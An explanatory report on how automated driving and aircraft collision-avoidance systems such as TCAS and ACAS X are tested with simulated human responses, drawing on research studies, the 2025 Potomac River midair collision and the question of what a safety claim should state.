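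The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems for human oversight, so that people can understand them, disregard their output and stop them. But this requirement doesn't apply directly to AI in cars, drones or marine equipment covered by the Union's existing safety laws for those products. The European Commission must take it into account when writing new rules under those laws. For most of the systems described here, the rules for each type of vehicle therefore matter more than the Act.

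### Manoeuvres the driver did not start

United Nations rules on cars distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. With Level 2 assistance, the car may control its speed and steering, but the driver must supervise it constantly and is responsible if it crashes. With Level 3 automated driving, the driver may stop watching the road under set conditions, such as on a motorway, and is not responsible for the driving until the system hands it back.

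In September 2024, regulators met in Geneva to discuss letting Level 2 cars start manoeuvres such as lane changes without the driver's confirmation. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, explained why the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, objected. Drivers would have to answer for manoeuvres the car had chosen, and they would have to watch a machine that nearly always works, which people do badly. The Council wanted regulators to prohibit such manoeuvres at Level 2 until scientists agreed that they were safe.

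According to Mütze, supporters of the rules reply that the driver's supervision makes up for the system's limits, so an assistance system doesn't have to handle every situation that an automated one must. They can also point to a study of Tesla drivers, which found that the drivers didn't trust the system to an unsafe degree. The study attributed this to the system's mistakes, which were frequent enough to keep the drivers alert.

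Mütze uses this explanation to criticise the rules. If drivers stay alert only because the system keeps failing, a better system will make them less attentive, and no regulator could require a car to fail regularly. In a study that Mütze cites, drivers who were used to assistance systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving themselves. The rules require the car to check that the driver is looking at the road, but a driver can do that without paying attention. The rules also allow up to five seconds of distraction, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 150 m.

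The objection is persuasive for a planned lane change, because the driver needs only a moment to confirm it. If the driver doesn't answer, the car can stay in its lane.

Mütze makes an exception for brief emergency manoeuvres, such as automatic braking or steering to a safe stop when the driver has collapsed. These don't require the driver to supervise a machine for hours, and waiting for confirmation would defeat their purpose. But they raise a harder question of fairness, because if the car swerves into the next lane by mistake, the driver has even less chance to stop it than with a lane change, yet still counts as the person driving under the Level 2 rules.

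## How can reliability be tested when the other traffic reacts?

Whether a human or the system should have the final say depends on how often each makes mistakes, but real emergencies are too rare to measure this reliably. Engineers therefore stage emergencies, mostly in simulators. They must decide how everyone in the simulated traffic will respond, and that decision can affect the results more than the choice of collision-avoidance system.

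### Where do a million dangerous encounters come from?

Recorded traffic contains very few near mid-air collisions. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, used an American radar network that had recorded more than 700,000 encounters with advisories since 2008. Even so, few of these encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision without TCAS, so they could not be used to measure its benefit.

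Researchers address this problem with a statistical encounter model. They use radar recordings of aircraft passing close to each other to work out how often each combination of height, speed and direction occurs, and how these change from second to second. A computer then generates new encounters with the same statistics. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used American model built from nine months of radar data.

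To avoid wasting time on harmless encounters, the computer can draw dangerous ones far more often than they really occur. Each encounter then gets a weight, w, that corrects for this:

Risk ratio = Σ w × P(near collision with the system) / Σ w × P(near collision without it)

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose a system cuts the chance of a near collision from 50% to 2% when the intruder flies straight, but only from 50% to 30% when the intruder turns late. If 5% of dangerous encounters involve a late turn, the risk ratio is 0.068. If 30% do, it is 0.208. ICAO's limit for a system like TCAS is 0.18 against intruders without a system, so the same equipment would pass in one airspace and fail in the other. (The percentages are invented.)

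Katz and colleagues tested advisories limited to speeding up or slowing down. Air taxi operators like the idea because the aircraft stays on its approved route. But in a head-on encounter, slowing down only delays the collision. When the aircraft receiving the advisories was a hovering helicopter, the risk ratio was 0.209 for changes of speed, 0.172 for turns and 0.028 for climbs and descents. A test without head-on or hovering encounters would have hidden much of this weakness.

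### Why can't engineers just replay real traffic?

The obvious way to test a self-driving car is to replay a recording of real traffic, with a simulated car running the new software in place of one of the recorded cars. The other vehicles move as they did in the recording, so they can't react when the simulated car makes a manoeuvre that the original car didn't.

Suppose a human driver in the recording travels at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind. In the replay, the new software brakes gently for a pedestrian near the kerb, at 2 metres per second squared, until the car is doing 10 metres per second. The recorded car behind keeps going at 15 metres per second and hits the simulated car after 5.25 seconds. This induced collision would rarely happen in real traffic, because almost any driver would have slowed down.

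Replay can also hide a collision. If the human driver in the recording signalled and edged over before changing lanes, the car in the next lane may have slowed to make room. Software that cuts in without warning gets the same gap in the replay, because the recorded car still slows at the same moment. On a real road, the other driver might not slow down without that warning, and the cars could collide.

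The error grows with time and with the size of the manoeuvre. The recording is still a fair guide for the first half second after a swerve, because no human driver could have reacted yet. Replay therefore works best for checking whether the software detects things correctly and worst for measuring how a manoeuvre affects third parties.

### How realistic are simulated road users?

In a reactive simulation, the other vehicles respond to the vehicle being tested, so the result depends on how well the simulated drivers imitate real ones. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation*, a recent paper on driving, the simulated traffic was fairly realistic except for waiting times at a stop line. However, the recordings used to build such models contain few emergencies, so the simulated drivers may be less realistic in emergencies.

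A simulation can produce the wrong number of collisions even if its drivers react as quickly as the average person. In the earlier example, two cars were 25 metres apart at 30 metres per second. If both now brake equally hard, the car behind stops in time only if its driver reacts within 25 / 30, or 0.83 seconds. If every simulated driver reacts in 0.8 seconds, there are no collisions. If half react in 0.5 seconds and half in 1.1, the average is still 0.8, but the slower half crash.

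To be realistic, simulated drivers also need to react differently from one another, as people did when they faced an oncoming car in Johnson and colleagues' simulator. A useful test would be whether they reproduce that variation in the same emergency. Matching thousands of hours of lane keeping is much easier and provides little evidence of how well they simulate a swerve.

### A system designed for a perfectly regular pilot

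In 2011, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, measured what happens when designers assume the wrong kind of response. They built three versions of an early form of ACAS X, each for a different pilot:

- The regular pilot always responds to the initial advisory after exactly five seconds and to any later one after three.
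- The pilot who drops out has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second, which also gives an average delay of five seconds. If the advisory changes, this pilot has a one-in-four chance of following the new one at once, and otherwise follows neither.
- The pilot who carries on starts in the same way, but after a change may keep following the old advisory, with a one-in-four chance of switching in each second.

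They then tested each version, and TCAS, with all three pilots in half a million encounters. The figures are near collisions per 100,000 encounters:

| Version | Regular pilot | Pilot who drops out | Pilot who carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the regular pilot | 5.78 | 14.0 | 9.31 |
| Built for the pilot who drops out | 5.86 | 7.19 | 6.45 |
| Built for the pilot who carries on | 7.28 | 7.86 | 6.73 |
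| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The version built for the regular pilot did best with that pilot, but had 142% more near collisions with the pilot who drops out. Testing it only with the regular pilot would not have revealed this.

Designing for the pilot who drops out made almost no difference to safety with the regular pilot. That version had 5.86 near collisions per 100,000 encounters instead of 5.78. If all the encounters had equal weight, the difference is less than one near collision in the whole test, which is far too small to be meaningful. The main drawback was slightly more frequent alerts, in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%, but this was still far below the 47.5% for TCAS.

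Part of the improvement comes from software that uses the aircraft's vertical speed to keep updating the probability that the pilot is following the advisory. If the pilot may continue with an old instruction, reversing it sooner also helps, because the change will take longer to have an effect.

The test has important limits. The sensors were perfect, and the researchers chose the one-in-six and one-in-four chances instead of measuring them. The intruder had no collision-avoidance system and never reacted to the own aircraft. The results therefore show how much the own pilot's response matters, but not what happens when the intruder responds unexpectedly.

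### When one of two pilots ignores the advisory

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested that in 2013, with a system on both aircraft. They made one pilot slow or completely unresponsive while the other behaved normally:

| What the pilots do | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond normally | 0.00881 | 0.00326 |
| The pilot with priority responds two seconds late | 0.0125 | 0.00743 |
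| The yielding pilot responds two seconds late | 0.0115 | 0.00795 |
| The yielding pilot never responds | 0.0514 | 0.0289 |
| The pilot with priority never responds | 0.0743 | 0.0380 |

ACAS X was safer than TCAS in every row, but its risk ratio rose by a factor of almost 12 when the pilot with priority did nothing, compared with about 8 for TCAS. A two-second delay more than doubled ACAS X's risk ratio. ICAO limits the risk ratio to 0.04 when the intruder also carries a collision-avoidance system. On these encounters, ACAS X would only just meet that limit if the pilot with priority did not respond, and TCAS would fail to meet it.

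Non-response is worse in the priority aircraft because the other aircraft must still choose a direction compatible with the priority aircraft's choice. For ACAS X, the induced part of the risk ratio rose from 0.0021 to 0.0244, so most of the extra near collisions would not have happened if the systems had not intervened.

A small share of unresponsive pilots is enough to change the overall result. If one priority pilot in ten ignored the advisory and everybody else responded normally, the risk ratio for ACAS X would be

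0.9 × 0.00326 + 0.1 × 0.0380 ≈ 0.0067

which is about double. Radar records show that pilots fail to respond much more often than that, though often for good reasons.

A simulation's accuracy also depends on which advisories pilots ignore. Suppose that following the advisory would prevent one near collision in 100 routine encounters and 50 in 100 dangerous ones. If pilots follow 80% of the routine advisories and 40% of the dangerous ones, the system would prevent about 21 near collisions across the 200 encounters. A simulation that applied the average response rate of 60% to every encounter would predict about 31.

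Londner and Moss measured the size of this error for TCAS. The risk ratio was 21% higher when each type of encounter had its own pilot response rate than when all types had a uniform rate of 66%. With TCAS on only one aircraft, it was 11% higher. Both figures are uncertain, because the response rates came from radar records of mostly safe encounters, and pilots might respond more often in a real emergency.

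### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find unusual failures. In the 2013 tests with ACAS X and normal pilots, only about one encounter in 100,000 ended in a near collision, so engineers would have to simulate about ten million encounters to get 100 examples.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes a direct search for failures in simulation. A simulator normally uses random numbers to decide how each pilot will fly in the next second. In this study, a program used Monte Carlo tree search to choose those numbers, and so controlled how the simulated pilots flew. It scored each run on how close the aircraft came and how probable the pilots' movements were, then spent more time on the most promising sequences.

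The search found a near collision in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters and 25% of the three-aircraft ones when it was applied to a prototype of ACAS X. The program was steering the aircraft towards near collisions, so these percentages are not failure rates. The search is useful for showing what goes wrong. Most of the near collisions had several causes. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. In others, a pilot was already accelerating the wrong way when the advisory came, or an aircraft turned sharply and left less time than the system had estimated.

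The search also found a deadlock between three aircraft. Usually, an aircraft that receives conflicting coordination messages from two others stays level while they go round it. In the deadlock, all three received conflicting messages, and the systems instructed all the pilots to fly at the same vertical speed. The pilots obeyed, so the aircraft gained no separation. By the researchers' measure, this sequence was billions of times more probable than another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft had to avoid traffic above and below it.

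The developers of ACAS X already knew about the deadlock, which is good evidence that the search finds real problems. But it can only find failures that the simulator allows. For example, it will miss the effects of a pilot ignoring an advisory if the simulated pilots can't do so. The search also probably exaggerates the danger of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft, because real pilots might change their behaviour after a traffic alert and the simulated ones didn't.

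### What can formal verification prove?

Formal verification uses calculation to cover every situation in a mathematical model, rather than a sample of them. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) applied it to an early version of ACAS X in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They divided the two aircraft's relative height and vertical speeds into a grid and calculated the probability of a near collision for each starting point 40 seconds before the aircraft met.

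The highest probability was 6.92 in 10,000. When the analysis included only cases in which the pilot responds to every advisory immediately, it fell to 2.30 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. In this model, nearly all the danger came from late or missing responses. No airline could ensure that pilots always respond immediately, so the lower figure alone would not describe a system in real use.

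The calculation also showed behaviour that random simulation could easily miss. When the aircraft were within 100 feet vertically and less than about 12 seconds from meeting, the system sometimes gave no advisory at all. No starting point had more than a 0.3% chance of leading to this situation. In another case, the system advised a climb for two seconds, cancelled it, and advised a descent one second later, even though the pilot had reacted perfectly.

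A proof of this kind is only as good as its model. The intruder in this one changed its vertical speed at random and did not react to the own aircraft. The grid was also an approximation. A finer grid lowered the calculated risk, which suggests that the coarse one overestimated it, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou don't claim that this is guaranteed. An intruder that reacts would make the model more realistic but much larger, for the same reason that systems treat vehicles in pairs.

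### Denser traffic and mixed equipment

A system that is reliable with one intruder may be much less reliable with two, as the 2009 three-aircraft study showed. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's results, when every aircraft carried ACAS X, the risk ratio was 0.00326 in two-aircraft encounters and 0.0723 in three-aircraft ones. At those ratios, the overall risk ratio for an airspace would be about 0.0040 if 1% of potential near collisions involved a third aircraft, and about 0.0102 if 10% did. In the 10% case, three-aircraft encounters would account for 71% of the remaining risk.

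Because three-aircraft encounters increase faster than two-aircraft ones as traffic grows, doubling randomly scattered traffic would multiply the number of near collisions by 4.7, starting from a share of 1%. The system itself wouldn't have changed. (This is only a rough guide, because the two risk ratios come from different sets of encounters and real traffic isn't random.)

Changing over from one system to another can also be riskier than the end result suggests. Asmar and Kochenderfer tried every combination of TCAS and ACAS X on three aircraft. The ranges below depend on which aircraft has priority:

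| Systems on the three aircraft | Risk ratio | Induced near collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on all three | 0.0840 | 65 |
| TCAS on two, ACAS X on one | 0.0781 to 0.0817 | 53 to 116 |
| TCAS on one, ACAS X on two | 0.0744 to 0.0774 | 49 to 89 |
| ACAS X on all three | 0.0723 | 44 |

The risk ratio falls with each aircraft that switches from TCAS to ACAS X, but induced near collisions rise at first. On average, they increase from 65 to 80 per million when one of the three aircraft switches, then fall to 72 when two have switched and to 44 when all three have. The worst case, at 116 per million, had ACAS X on the aircraft with the lowest priority. Regulators would miss this temporary increase if they tested only all-TCAS and all-ACAS X fleets, which is a reason to test mixed fleets too. Total near collisions still fall, so the increase isn't a reason to keep TCAS.

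### What can a field trial add?

A field trial uses real people, so it doesn't have to imitate them, but it can't measure very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a new system was no worse than the present rate of one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, airlines would have to fly it for nearly 2 billion hours without a collision.

Trials work much better for frequent events. A few hundred runs were enough to compare the cafeteria robot's planners, because unsafe runs were common. Alerts, hard braking and refusals to give way are also common enough to count. Engineers can compare these counts with the simulator's and correct the simulated people where the counts differ. In a similar check, Londner and Moss's model predicted an average response rate of 66% in simulated encounters, close to the 62% in radar records away from parallel runways.

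Such a check makes a simulation more believable for ordinary traffic, but it can't confirm that the simulation correctly predicts the rare reactions that cause collisions. Crash investigations provide some evidence about those reactions, though only after serious harm has occurred, and they also reveal conditions that the designers had left out.

### The advisory that TCAS could not give

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's TCAS detected the helicopter and sounded a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision, but it never issued a resolution advisory.

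Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that TCAS worked as designed. TCAS gives no advisories below 900 feet when descending or below 1,100 feet when climbing. The designers chose these limits to avoid unnecessary advisories near airports. ACAS Xa has the same limits.

Investigators simulated the accident with other settings:

| Change | Effect in the simulated accident conditions |
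|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with the present limits | Traffic alert 8 seconds earlier |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 90% lower |
| A development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS unchanged on the jet | Risk of a near collision more than 50% lower |

This is strong evidence that the limit mattered in this accident, but it isn't enough to set a new one. Regulators also need to know how many safe landings an advisory would interrupt, and whether a jet that suddenly climbs away from the runway would encounter other traffic. The simulations of one collision can't show either.

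A single risk ratio can hide a limit of this kind. Suppose TCAS has a risk ratio of 0.1 wherever it gives advisories, but 5% of potential near collisions happen below the limit, where it gives no advisories and so prevents none of them. The overall risk ratio is then 0.145, and about a third of the remaining risk is below the limit.

The danger near the airport was foreseeable. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) counts 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two nearby routes came within 500 feet of each other. The route design left about 75 feet of vertical separation between a helicopter at its maximum recommended height and a jet landing on the runway in question. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design,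 oversight and risk management by the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army.

Below the limit, TCAS can only prompt the pilots to look for the other aircraft. Investigators tested this in a simulator with two airline crews, who received the alert at about the same point on the approach. One crew continued the approach. The other crew's jet got too high while the captain was looking for the helicopter, and he abandoned the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated the workload as intolerable, even though conditions were calmer than on the night of the accident. Two crews are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that a pilot may have very little attention left for a task the designers relied on pilots to do.

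Pilots may also not know when they have to take over. The NTSB asked five of the airline's pilots at what height TCAS stops giving advisories, and only one answered correctly. The helicopter's crew believed they had the jet in sight, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

An earlier warning might have helped the helicopter's crew. The jet was broadcasting its position, and a simulation indicated that the navigation app ForeFlight could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. The NTSB wants aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives these broadcasts. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB* that in September 2026 the agency judged 11 of the Federal Aviation Administration's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In.

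### What should a safety claim state?

"ACAS X has a risk ratio of 0.00326" is true of one test, but a regulator could do little with it. A more useful claim would be:

*In simulated American encounters between two aircraft that both carry the 2013 research version, about ten in a million end in a near collision. The system induces about six of these and fails to prevent three or four. Both pilots respond after five seconds. If one never responds, the risk ratio may rise to 0.038. The tests did not include a third aircraft.*

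The longer version gives the model of how other traffic responds, and a second result for a less favourable response. A range is better than a single figure because nobody knows exactly how people will respond. For a car, the claim should give the distance and reaction time of the driver behind. For a ship, it should state whether the other crews follow the COLREGs, and for a satellite, whether other operators share their planned manoeuvres.

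The claim should also give the traffic density and mix of equipment in the test, and the conditions in which the system doesn't act. A company that wants to use the system in busier traffic should have to test it again, because good results in light traffic are not evidence about what happens when there are vehicles on both sides.

Tests should report the collisions a system induces separately from those it prevents, because different people bear the risk. They should count collisions involving any nearby vehicle, even if the vehicle being tested never touches it. Otherwise, a car that makes two others collide, as the stopped Waymo apparently did near the Golden Gate Bridge, will be recorded as having caused no collisions.

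Finally, the claim should describe what the person is supposed to do, how long they have, and how often people managed it in tests with realistic workloads. It should also cover what happens if the person does nothing. If that outcome is unacceptable, the system's safety depends on the person, and the company has to show that the person can do the job.
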